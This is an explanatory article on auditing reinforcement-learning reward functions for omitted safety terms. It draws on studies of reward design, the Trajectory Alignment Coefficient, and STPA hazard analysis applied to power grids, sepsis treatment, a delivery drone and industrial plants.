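Researchers have noticed some of these gaps. The survey of rewards for rerouting power noted that they leave out outages. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems for grid control, notes that earlier work for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions had not explored tasks with explicit safety constraints. It adds costs for cutting off customers, splitting the grid into islands, and overloading or losing lines. These costs arise when the damage happens, so they do not measure how vulnerable an intact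 grid is to the next failure. Nobody seems to have audited grid rewards for missing voltage or frequency terms.

A blank in the table is not always a fault. If a simulator calculates only steady power flows, its frequency never changes, so a frequency term could not affect what an agent learns there. The gap could still matter on a real grid. Other parts of a system may also provide the protection. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, the reward penalises excessive line flows and voltages during training, and a separate safety system enforces limits when the controller is in use. An auditor should therefore read the reward together with the simulator and any separate safeguards.

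*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* uses a mostly positive reward because an agent that keeps losing points might learn to collapse the power grid early. At −1 per step, for example, running the grid for 1,000 steps would return −1,000, while a blackout after ten steps would return −10.

### How experts write rewards

Designers could run such checks on their own rewards, but most seem to rely on watching how an agent behaves. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world.

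The agent's goal was to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another. The agent became thirsty at random and could not eat while thirsty. Each participant's reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Participants had only four numbers to choose, yet 53% of them submitted a reward that failed to express the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easier layout could have missed the fault.

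The main cause was that participants rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 × 200 = 60 points without ever eating, and this was the best policy under that reward. Overall, 83% of participants rated states this way, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

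Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards under two settings for the weight given to later rewards, and the two resulting rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. An agent's behavior during development may therefore reflect the algorithm as much as the reward.

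The study covers a single toy problem in which the researchers knew the true goal. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so they could choose bad values but could not leave out either condition.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues used the same hunger-and-thirst task to test how well 11 practitioners judge rewards written by someone else. Participants saw 12 runs ranked from best to worst, supposedly by an expert but actually by the task's true score. They then repeatedly chose which of two reward formulas matched the ranking better.

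With only the formulas and the ranked runs, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function". However, three participants made no mistakes, so some people can choose correctly without help.

In two other conditions, participants also saw a score for each formula, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of runs agrees with a person's. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the score alone, and 95% with the score and a chart comparing the two rankings. For every pair of runs that the person has ranked, a program checks whether the reward gives the same order:

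σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of runs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the two runs in each pair share the same distribution of initial states.

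For example, a person ranks four driving options from best to worst: a successful drive, staying parked, a drive with a 10% risk of a crash, and a certain crash. The driving reward of 10, 0 and −50 swaps the middle two. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67.

The rank correlation coefficient can reveal a missing quantity only if the ranked runs differ in that quantity. Suppose the reward for a robot that scratches itches counts only strokes on the itch, and a nurse ranks three runs with 10, 6 and 2 strokes. If all three are gentle and the nurse prefers more strokes, the two rankings match and the coefficient is 1, even though the reward omits force. If the robot presses dangerously hard in the run with 10 strokes, the nurse ranks that run last. The rankings then agree on one pair of runs and disagree on two, so the coefficient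 falls to (1 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ −0.33.

A low score can come from a wrong weight as well as a missing term. To tell which, the auditor can check whether any weights on the existing terms would reproduce the person's ranking, as with the two routes that differed only in a bird's nest. Here none would, because a positive weight on strokes ranks the dangerous run first and a negative weight ranks 2 strokes above 6. The reward therefore needs another term.

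Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs from one region of the environment can hide disagreement elsewhere, and recommend choosing runs with clearly different behaviour. They took their own runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small task, scores based on 12 runs closely matched scores based on 1,200, but this may not hold where a harm is rare.

### Tuning weights with the coefficient

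Choosing between two finished formulas is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. The participants saw 15 pairs of runs, and one of the researchers had marked the better run in each pair. After each change to the weights, all 11 saw the new returns for both runs in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

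Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time otherwise. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. Tuning still took many adjustments, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The study assumed that the eight features were enough to express the goal, so it did not test whether the coefficient helps people find a missing feature. The 2025 study did not test this either, because participants only chose between finished reward functions.

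The follow-up also introduces Soft-TAC, which trains a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. Preferences that the model gets badly wrong have almost no influence on further training. Muslimani and colleagues present this as an advantage, because such preferences may be human errors or may depend on context that the features do not capture. But that context may include an omitted safety quantity, so these preferences may be the best evidence that a term is missing. Someone looking for omissions should set them aside and examine them.

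A reward function can also include a term but give it so little weight that it has almost no effect. In a racing simulator, Soft-TAC learned from preferences for aggressive driving and gave the collision term a weight close to zero. An auditor who checked only the feature names would have concluded that the reward covered collisions.

### Automatic screening of reward code

Language models could do some of this reading, but no one seems to have published how often they identify missing safety terms in reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems that write and revise rewards. Only four clearly helped, and none of those involves looking for missing terms.

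Some of these systems screen candidate rewards before training a policy. One method, CARD, keeps runs from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful runs above the failed ones. This automates the check on preference orderings, but it depends on the definition of success. If a robot scratches the itch but bruises the patient, CARD may count the run as a success, and a reward that ignores force will then pass this check.

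## Case studies of hazard analysis applied to objectives

CARD would stop counting the bruised patient as a success if its definition of failure included bruising. Hazard analysis can identify such harms before anyone writes a reward or trains a policy. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which researchers have often applied to learning systems.

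### STPA step by step

1. List the losses, meaning anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injury or a failed mission.
2. List the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings.
3. Invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. "Aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance".
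4. Draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls each process, through which actions and with what feedback.
5. Identify unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard in some context.
6. Write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe one might not take effect.

The definition of a hazard separates what engineers can control from what they can't. In the handbook's example, the wind and the position of the nearest city affect whether a nuclear accident kills anyone, but engineers cannot control the wind and may not be able to control where the city is. They can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard, even when the wind would carry the material away from people.

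"The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" belongs on the list of hazards. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of that hazard, and causes come later in the analysis. Analysts who begin with the brakes may overlook other causes, such as a command to brake that comes too late.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to provide it, provide it when it does harm, provide it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too briefly. Each case depends on context. For example, automatic braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off.

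Loss scenarios often involve a controller whose model of the process is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, so the computer registers a landing and disables the thrusters in mid-air. The craft can crash without any part breaking. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

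An objective can also appear in a loss scenario, because a controller with accurate information about the system may still choose an unsafe action if that action scores best on the objective.

### Auditing the power-line objective

In the invented grid example, Plan A takes all 100 MW from the remote plant over two 80 MW lines, while Plan B takes 20 MW from the local plant and costs $800 an hour more. The losses to prevent are a power cut and an injury or damage from an overheated line. Three hazards could lead to them:

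- Supply falls short of demand.
- A line carries more than 80 MW.
- Losing either line would leave the other carrying more than 80 MW.

Plan A creates a hazard of future overload even though each line now carries only 50 MW. A month of trial operation without a trip cannot reveal this hazard. An analyst can find it by asking what would happen if lightning struck a line, and the worst-case wording in the definition of a hazard prompts that question.

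The control structure is simple. A planning program sets the output of both plants and receives readings of demand, plant output and line flows, and a human operator can overrule it. The action "run the local plant at 20 MW" can go wrong in all four ways:

| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner leaves the local plant off while demand is 100 MW, as in Plan A |
| Provided in a harmful way | The planner runs the local plant at only 10 MW, so one line would have to carry 90 MW after a trip |
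| Too late | The planner starts the local plant only after a line has tripped |
| Stopped too soon | The planner turns off the local plant while demand is still above 80 MW |

The planner might leave the local plant off for several reasons. A faulty meter might show demand of 75 MW, or an old table might list the lines at 100 MW each. The planner might also have all the right information and choose Plan A because it is cheaper. Better meters would not help in that case, because the problem is in the objective.

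To audit the objective, the analyst writes each safety constraint in a table and asks which term enforces it. The table also needs a column for other safeguards. Suppose the planner automatically rejects any plan that fails to meet demand or overloads a line in normal operation:

| Safety constraint | Term in the objective | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Supply must meet demand | None | The planner rejects plans that supply too little |
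| Neither line may carry more than 80 MW | None | The planner rejects plans that overload a line |
| After the loss of one line, the other must carry no more than 80 MW | None | None |

Only the constraint on the surviving line has no protection, so it may be missing from the objective. The attribution test confirms that the objective is at fault, because the objective scores Plan A higher.

A term can appear in the table and still be too weak to enforce its constraint. A penalty of $10 per MW of overload would fill the empty cell but fall well short of the $40 needed to change the choice. The analyst should therefore compare each penalty with what the system gains by breaking the constraint.

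No published study seems to have applied exactly this table to a reward function. The closest work concerns the treatment of sepsis.

### Sudden changes in a sepsis drug

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors often treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which learned from hospital records to recommend doses of both. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

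*Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) identified a possible danger from the design of the AI Clinician, which chooses each dose from the patient's current state and ignores earlier states. It could therefore recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose, whereas clinicians normally adjust the dose gradually. The effect of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, changes within minutes. A sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

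Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested for these changes in a related system that learned from the same hospital database. The system's reward was 15 for survival and −15 for death, with smaller intermediate amounts for changes in organ function and blood lactate. The reward had no term for changes in dose.

The system chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Jia and colleagues counted the patients for whom the dose jumped between the lowest and highest levels in a single step. They then modified the system and counted again:

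| Policy | Patients with the largest jump, out of 2,160 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified policy | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The estimated returns are consistent with a safety quantity missing from the reward. The reward had no term for abrupt dose changes, and the policy with the most of them had the highest estimated return. But the policies also differed in how often they gave the drug, and the returns were estimated from old records. Comparing two courses of treatment that differ only in how abruptly the dose changes would better test whether the omission explains the result.

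Jia and colleagues gave the system an extra input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty for dose jumps above 0.75. They put the penalty in the loss function, which training minimises to improve the network's predictions of future reward, and left the reward unchanged. The extra input matters because a system cannot reliably learn to avoid something it cannot observe. An auditor who finds the right penalty in an objective should therefore also check that the system receives the information it needs to respond.

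The study doesn't show how much each modification helped. As published, the penalty may have done little, because it depends on which dose the network rates highest, and a tiny adjustment to the network usually doesn't change that choice. Training by small adjustments would then get almost no guidance from the penalty, although the code may handle this differently. The threshold also leaves a gap. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 isn't penalized, because the difference of 0.746 is below the threshold.

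This case is one of the better candidates for a real omission that experts identified before release. The AI Clinician was a proof of concept, and the researchers tested the related system on records rather than patients. However, the idea came from clinical knowledge and from reading the design, and neither paper reports a formal hazard analysis. Habli and Lawton co-wrote both papers, which appeared in the same year, so the prediction and the measurement are not independent.

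### A requirement that was too easy to meet

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) presented the formal analysis a year later. It used SHARD, which is related to a method from the chemical industry. Analysts follow the flow of information through a system and apply five prompts to each step: omission, commission (doing something nobody intended), early, late and incorrect. The team consisted of two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers.

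They found six hazards in the delivery of vasopressors, including a sudden change of dose. Working back through the hospital's procedures, they listed 19 possible causes of that hazard. Some were mechanical, such as a kink in the line to the patient. Another was a doctor who accepts a bad recommendation out of too much trust in the machine. Five causes lay in the design and training of the learning system:

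- inputs that leave out important facts about the patient
- a "coarse" reward function
- an unsuitable loss function
- poorly chosen training settings
- unsuitable training data

Jia and colleagues wrote a requirement for each of these five causes, which is close to matching constraints with parts of the objective. But the requirement for the reward was only that it be "appropriate" and allow the system to recognise the desired clinical outcome. They treated the existing reward, based on survival, organ function and lactate, as meeting this requirement. They initially treated the existing inputs and loss function as adequate too.

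The trained policy still produced the largest jumps in 35% of patients, and the team went back to change the inputs and the loss function. A more specific question would have exposed the gap without any training. For the constraint "the dose must change gradually", the auditor would have had to name the term that penalises abrupt changes, and the objective had no such term.

The team's overall requirement was that sudden changes should be close to clinicians' practice. They judged that the modified policy met this requirement, although it made sudden changes in 8% of patients, compared with 3% for clinicians. A numerical limit set beforehand would have made this easier to judge.

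The analysis by Jia and colleagues shows how a team can trace one clinical hazard to several parts of a learning system. They already knew about the sudden changes from the 2020 study, so the analysis does not show that SHARD would have found the problem without that knowledge.

Later research still has this problem. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which simulates treatment using a task built from hospital data, acknowledges that policies trained on it may change vasopressor doses abruptly. *TECM* (2025) argues that sepsis systems need more than a reward for the final outcome, and says that reward design for continuously varying treatments is largely unexplored.

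### Penalties for four dangerous decisions

A later study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), added penalties to the AI Clinician's reward. The study applied AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that links the hazards of a whole system to safety requirements for its machine learning component, then to evidence that the component meets them. AMLAS covers data, training, testing and deployment, and developers can repeat the cycle as they learn more.

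According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Jia noticed during this work that no fixed rule stopped the AI Clinician from making obviously dangerous decisions. Clinicians on the team then chose four situations in which a patient would receive far too much or too little treatment. The team counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in the hospital records:

| Dangerous decision | Data points with a patient in this condition | Share in which clinicians made the decision |
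|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and a sign of low fluid volume | 661 | 54% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision and retrained the system. They chose the figure by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy. Across 984,269 data points, the number of dangerous decisions changed as follows:

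| Policy | Dangerous decisions | Compared with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | – |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 7% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 12% fewer |

The original system, rewarded only for survival, already made fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians. The new penalties removed another 1,150 dangerous decisions, about 6% of the original system's total. In the remaining cases, the expected gain in survival may have outweighed the penalty, or training may have failed to find a safer choice. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

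The original reward omitted some harm. High blood pressure can cause a stroke, and a patient who had a stroke but lived for 90 days counted as a complete success. The reward already covered fatal harm, because a dose that kills patients lowers the survival rate, so the new penalties mainly gave the system an earlier and clearer signal of that harm. That signal could help most where the records contain few examples, such as the 661 data points with low blood pressure and low fluid volume.

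To apply the attribution test, the researchers would need to score both policies by the original reward. The published estimates were 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one, but each policy was scored by its own reward. The added penalties alone would probably lower the retrained policy's score, so the difference is little evidence about survival.

Some of the decisions the team labelled dangerous may have been reasonable. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in less ill patients, perhaps because they judged that those patients could tolerate it. The data probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Certain patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

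A fixed penalty on decisions labelled dangerous can harm patients when such a decision would improve their chance of survival. Suppose survival earns 100 points, death earns −100, and a decision labelled dangerous loses 30. Raising the chance of survival by 15 percentage points adds 0.15 × 200 = 30 points, which only offsets the penalty. The system would therefore avoid a decision labelled dangerous even if it raised the patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

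Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their list of hazards was incomplete. They chose scenarios that the available records could represent, and mention others that a finished system should cover, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure. All four scenarios assess one decision at a time, so none covers a sudden change between two doses. Jia, an author of both studies, had measured that hazard two years earlier. A table that carried every known constraint from one study to the next would have included it.

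The study used past records, so no patient received treatment based on the retrained system's advice. The system's recommendations matched the experts' rules more often, but this does not establish that patients would have been safer.

### A drone that succeeded while flying too close

In the sepsis studies, experts judged the doses a system recommended. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, used STPA to decide what to measure while a simulated delivery drone flew through a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver its package within 0.5 metres of the target.

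One neural network turned the drone's sensor readings directly into flight commands, so an ordinary control structure was of limited use. Senczyszyn and colleagues instead divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They trained the drone on the whole mission, then tested each phase separately under varied conditions.

The published results are for obstacle avoidance. The researchers applied the four forms of unsafe control action to it: the drone might fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there was none, react too late, or turn too weakly. They then ran 20 flights in each condition:

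| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |

With one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded every time but still broke the rule that it stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. An evaluator who recorded only successes would have missed this. The analysts caught it because they had turned the hazard "the drone comes too close to obstacles" into a measurable constraint. They did not have to discover the quantity, since the drone's operating requirements already included the minimum distance.

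Senczyszyn and colleagues changed the reward to penalize flying too close and added training stages with increasing wind. These changes suggest that they blamed the reward for the close flying and the policy for the failures in wind. They did not report results after retraining, so it is unclear whether either change worked.

It is also unclear whether the drone's original reward omitted distance or gave it too little weight. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the reward covered "basic safety constraints" and came from two earlier papers, but they do not print its formula or compare the return of a close flight with that of a wider one. The drone case is therefore only a possible example of an omitted safety quantity.

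A new term may still be too weak. To score the tests, the researchers used this formula, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − d) / 0.25

At 0.10 metres, the penalty is −3. If the training reward used the same formula, a drone that spent two steps at that distance would lose 6 points. If it took longer on the wider path and lost 8 points as a result, flying too close would still score higher.

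The study's published constraints also leave gaps. The analysts listed three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. Both constraints concern distance from obstacles. Inverting the other hazards, as the handbook recommends, would add a constraint on recovery, and an auditor would then ask whether any reward term enforced it.

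Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions like those in training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems too generous, because one of the 20 flights failed at that wind speed and the drone broke the distance rule even in still air. Twenty successes are also weak evidence, since a drone that fails on 14% of flights has about a 5% chance of completing 20 in a row.

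### How rarely hazard analysts examine the objective

Most applications of STPA to learning systems don't include the people who design the objective. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers on systems such as self-driving cars, ships and collaborative robots. Only two modelled development as well as operation. The other 29 modelled only operation, so their diagrams couldn't show a developer leaving a term out of a reward function.

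This count doesn't prove that 29 teams overlooked a faulty reward. Many learning systems, such as object recognition systems, learn from labelled examples and have no reward function. An analyst could also mention the objective in a loss scenario without drawing its designer in the control structure. But a method that prompts analysts to examine each control action is unlikely to lead them to the reward if nobody has included reward design as one of those actions.

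Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds the developers and each stage of their work to the control structure. They applied it to an emergency braking system for cars that was trained by reinforcement learning. They treated the developer as a controller and reward design as a control action. Their list of unsafe control actions includes "Incomplete reward function design", with the explanation that a developer may neglect secondary goals.

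This describes an omission almost exactly, but only as a general possibility. The case study identifies reward design as a place to look, but doesn't name a goal that was missing from the braking system's reward. Its worked example of causes and remedies concerns a different fault, errors in the network's estimates of future reward.

Qi and colleagues also compare DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA study of emergency braking. In their own judgement, STPA found a partial set of hazards and DeepSTPA a comprehensive one, but DeepSTPA was slower and more difficult. They do not report how many hazards each method found or check either method against known accidents, so the comparison provides no detection rate.

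DeepSTPA becomes more useful if the analyst treats each reward term as a control action and considers the four ways it could be unsafe. For a penalty on the scratching robot's force, these might be:

- **Not provided:** the reward has no penalty for force.
- **Provided in a harmful way:** the penalty is too small, or it depends on a poor measure of force.
- **Wrong time:** the robot receives the penalty only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to learn which movement caused it.
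- **Wrong duration:** the penalty applies only while the tool is near the itch, so the robot can press on the arm as it moves away.

This exercise distinguishes a missing term from a badly weighted one and can reveal a term that works for only part of the task. The analyst must still know the task well enough to think of force.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and uses language models to assist with it for machine learning software. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI systems and treats people, organisations and algorithms as possible controllers. Analysts could therefore include whoever writes the objective as a controller.

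In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks for the most advanced AI models mentioned workshops and expert discussions but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius's demonstration of STPA covers a model in use but not its development, so it does not examine the objective used to train the model.

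## Hazard analysis compared with known accidents and rival methods

The sepsis and drone teams could not count the hazards they missed, because nobody had a complete list to check against. An accident reveals at least one hazard that belongs on such a list. Researchers can then give the system's original design to analysts who haven't heard about the accident and see whether they identify its cause. Engineers have tried this on nuclear and chemical plants, where the controllers follow rules that people wrote and don't learn to maximise an objective.

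### A cooling system that switched itself off

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include power companies, compared six ways of analysing hazards in digital control systems. In September 2013 it presented the results to advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants. The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), describes a real event used as a test case.

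The system involved pumps water into a reactor when the water level falls too low. Steam passes through an admission valve and a governor valve to a turbine, which drives the pump. Two features of the digital controller mattered:

- When the admission valve is 17% open, a switch sends an "enable" signal, which tells the controller that the reactor needs water.
- If the turbine reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute before that signal arrives, the controller closes the governor valve. A turbine that spins without a demand for water suggests a leak, and cutting off the steam protects it.

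A turbine that starts from rest can't reach 1,000 revolutions before the signal arrives. But before one routine test, the admission valve was leaking and the turbine was already turning at about 700. The operators didn't know, because their display showed water flow but not turbine speed. When they started the system, the turbine passed 1,000 revolutions too early and the controller closed the governor valve. They tried two or three times, and the system shut itself off each time.

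Apart from the leak, everything worked as designed. The controller had a rule to protect the turbine but no rule that put a real demand for water first. An incomplete objective can have the same gap. If a learned controller lost 100 points for damaging the turbine and its objective had no term for delivering water, it would score best by never starting the pump.

### A blind test of one method

EPRI gave a block diagram of the system to two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Blandine Antoine and John Thomas, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, and asked them to apply the method. Neither knew about the event. About three days later, they returned a list of things that could make the system misbehave. Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team told them to stop because the list included the cause. The plant had attributed the event to an enable signal that arrived too late, and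 had bypassed the switch so that the controller would receive the signal immediately.

STPA therefore identified a real fault from a diagram, within days and without the benefit of hindsight. However, the published analysis matches the real event less closely than this suggests. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, shows part of the analysis, which lists 14 possible causes for one unsafe action, opening the governor valve further when the turbine is already too fast. Three of those causes concern a late signal. In the real event, the controller closed the valve, and the danger was a lack of water. None of the 14 causes involves a turbine already turning because of a leak.

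The slide may understate what the analysts found. Geddes said that one hazardous action they identified was "closing the governor valve at the wrong time", and recalled that Thomas had warned the engineers not to assume that a closed valve doesn't leak. A designer who received the list before the event would still have had to decide which entries deserved a repair. Geddes said only that the full list included more than the one cause, so the test shows that the analysis found that cause but not what share of the other entries were false leads.

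Nobody tested a rival method in the same way. Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, calls the work a "blind study to test multiple methods", but the NRC transcript describes only the two STPA analysts as blind. Geddes told the committee that two older methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis, would not have revealed the problem. FMEA usually starts from the failure of a single part and works out the consequences, while fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. He is probably right, since both methods are used mainly to find things that break, and the controller had not broken. But this was his judgement, and nobody checked it by giving the diagram to a fresh team of FMEA or fault tree analysts.

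### A second event, and another method

EPRI's other real event involved pumps that supply cooling water to a power plant's condenser. The plant needed four of them to run at full power. While replacing a failed communication module, technicians dropped a screw that short-circuited the backplane, the board that connects the modules. This disabled a second module and cut off one half of the control system from the other. Valves closed automatically when they lost their signal, too few pumps were left, and the plant shut down.

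Engineers with 30 years' experience of FMEA had not listed a failed backplane. "We could have, we should have and we would have, but we didn't", Geddes said. A fault tree did better, showing the surprised team that the loss of two communication modules could stop the plant despite all the spare pumps.

The team then tried a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts take each intended flow or signal and apply guide words such as "no" or "more" to it. They asked what would happen if a module had no carrier signal, which led them to the backplane and so to a single cause that could disable both modules. They needed a trained facilitator to take them through the process at least twice. They also already knew about the event and were looking for a method that would find it. This result is weaker evidence for HAZOP than the blind test is for STPA, because people who know the answer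 can steer almost any method towards it.

EPRI's team doubted that any single method could be both thorough and affordable, and suggested combining methods instead of naming one as best. For example, an analyst could use fault trees to find dangerous equipment behaviours and STPA to find how the software might cause them.

### The committee's objections

John Stetkar, a member of the committee, was unimpressed by the blind test. He called STPA "nothing more than a truth table", a table of every combination of conditions. A person still has to judge whether each row is dangerous, and will lose interest long before the end of a large table. He also pointed out that designers of diesel generators had been bypassing this kind of protective function for 50 years. An engineer with that experience might have spotted the fault without a formal method.

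Thomas replied that the table is only half of STPA, and that its purpose is to remind experts of things they might otherwise forget. Analysts can also shorten the table. The one for the governor valve was reduced to about seven rows.

Stetkar's worry about size is reasonable. If every condition has three possible states, five conditions make 243 rows and ten make 59,049. Software can do some of the work. Thomas's slides include an example about when it is dangerous to leave a certain steam valve open. Four conditions with two states each make 16 rows, and three rules are enough to fill them in. The program can also flag rows in which every choice is dangerous. In seven of the 16, a pipe or tube has burst and the other cooling is inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open both create a hazard. The same check would help someone writing an objective find situations in which two penalties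 conflict and their relative size decides what the system does, but it cannot add a condition that nobody listed.

### A fire that a HAZOP review missed

A second blind test took place at a fertiliser plant. Jamal and colleagues published the comparison in 2022, and Leveson (2026) summarises it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP review of the system that removes carbon dioxide, and independent reviewers checked the results. The review produced 436 recommended actions but no requirement to shut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, shut down. That gap contributed to a hydrogen fire.

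A separate team later applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the system went into operation. They had not heard about the fire, yet they identified its causes and the corrections the plant made afterwards. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

The missing shut-off resembles an omission from an objective more closely than the dropped screw does. HAZOP searches for deviations from the intended design, and the absence of a shut-off is not a deviation if the design never included one. Similarly, a team that applied "no", "more" and "less" to every term of the scratching robot's reward would discuss too few strokes and too many, but might never consider a quantity that the reward leaves out. STPA starts from the fire or the injury, so it doesn't depend on the design including the right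 quantity.

However, the comparison was unfair to HAZOP. It counted only one hazard, the cause of a fire that the plant's HAZOP review had already failed to anticipate, so HAZOP was certain to miss it. Accident records contain only the hazards that got past earlier checks. If a HAZOP review catches 19 of 20 hazards and the plant fixes those 19, only the twentieth can cause an accident, and HAZOP scores zero out of one on a test based on that accident. Some of the 436 actions may have prevented other fires, but the record doesn't show whether they did.

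The STPA team could also ask questions about the plant, and the people who answered may have known about the fire. Leveson, who developed STPA, considers this the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far, and says there have been very few. She also warns that published comparisons often compare experienced HAZOP teams with STPA beginners, which would bias results against STPA.

STPA passed both blind tests, but someone chose each event and decided what counted as finding it, so the events are not a random sample of accidents. Even in a random sample, two successes out of two would be compatible with a detection rate from about 16% to 100%, at 95% confidence.

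### Experiments with students and regulators

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but STPA took longer for people with little or no experience.

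The students' longer time doesn't contradict the fertiliser study, in which STPA was quicker, because the team in that study had years of practice. Leveson reports that companies in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard methods, especially once their staff had learned it. A developer who asks machine learning engineers to try STPA for the first time should expect them to work at the students' pace.

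A method can also produce a wider range of requirements without detecting a larger share of hazards. Suppose a system has ten serious hazards. One method produces 40 requirements that cover six of them, and another produces 15 requirements that cover eight. The first method ranks higher by number of requirements but misses twice as many serious hazards. To measure detection rates, an experimenter needs a list of the serious hazards, which experts have to write using methods that may also miss some.

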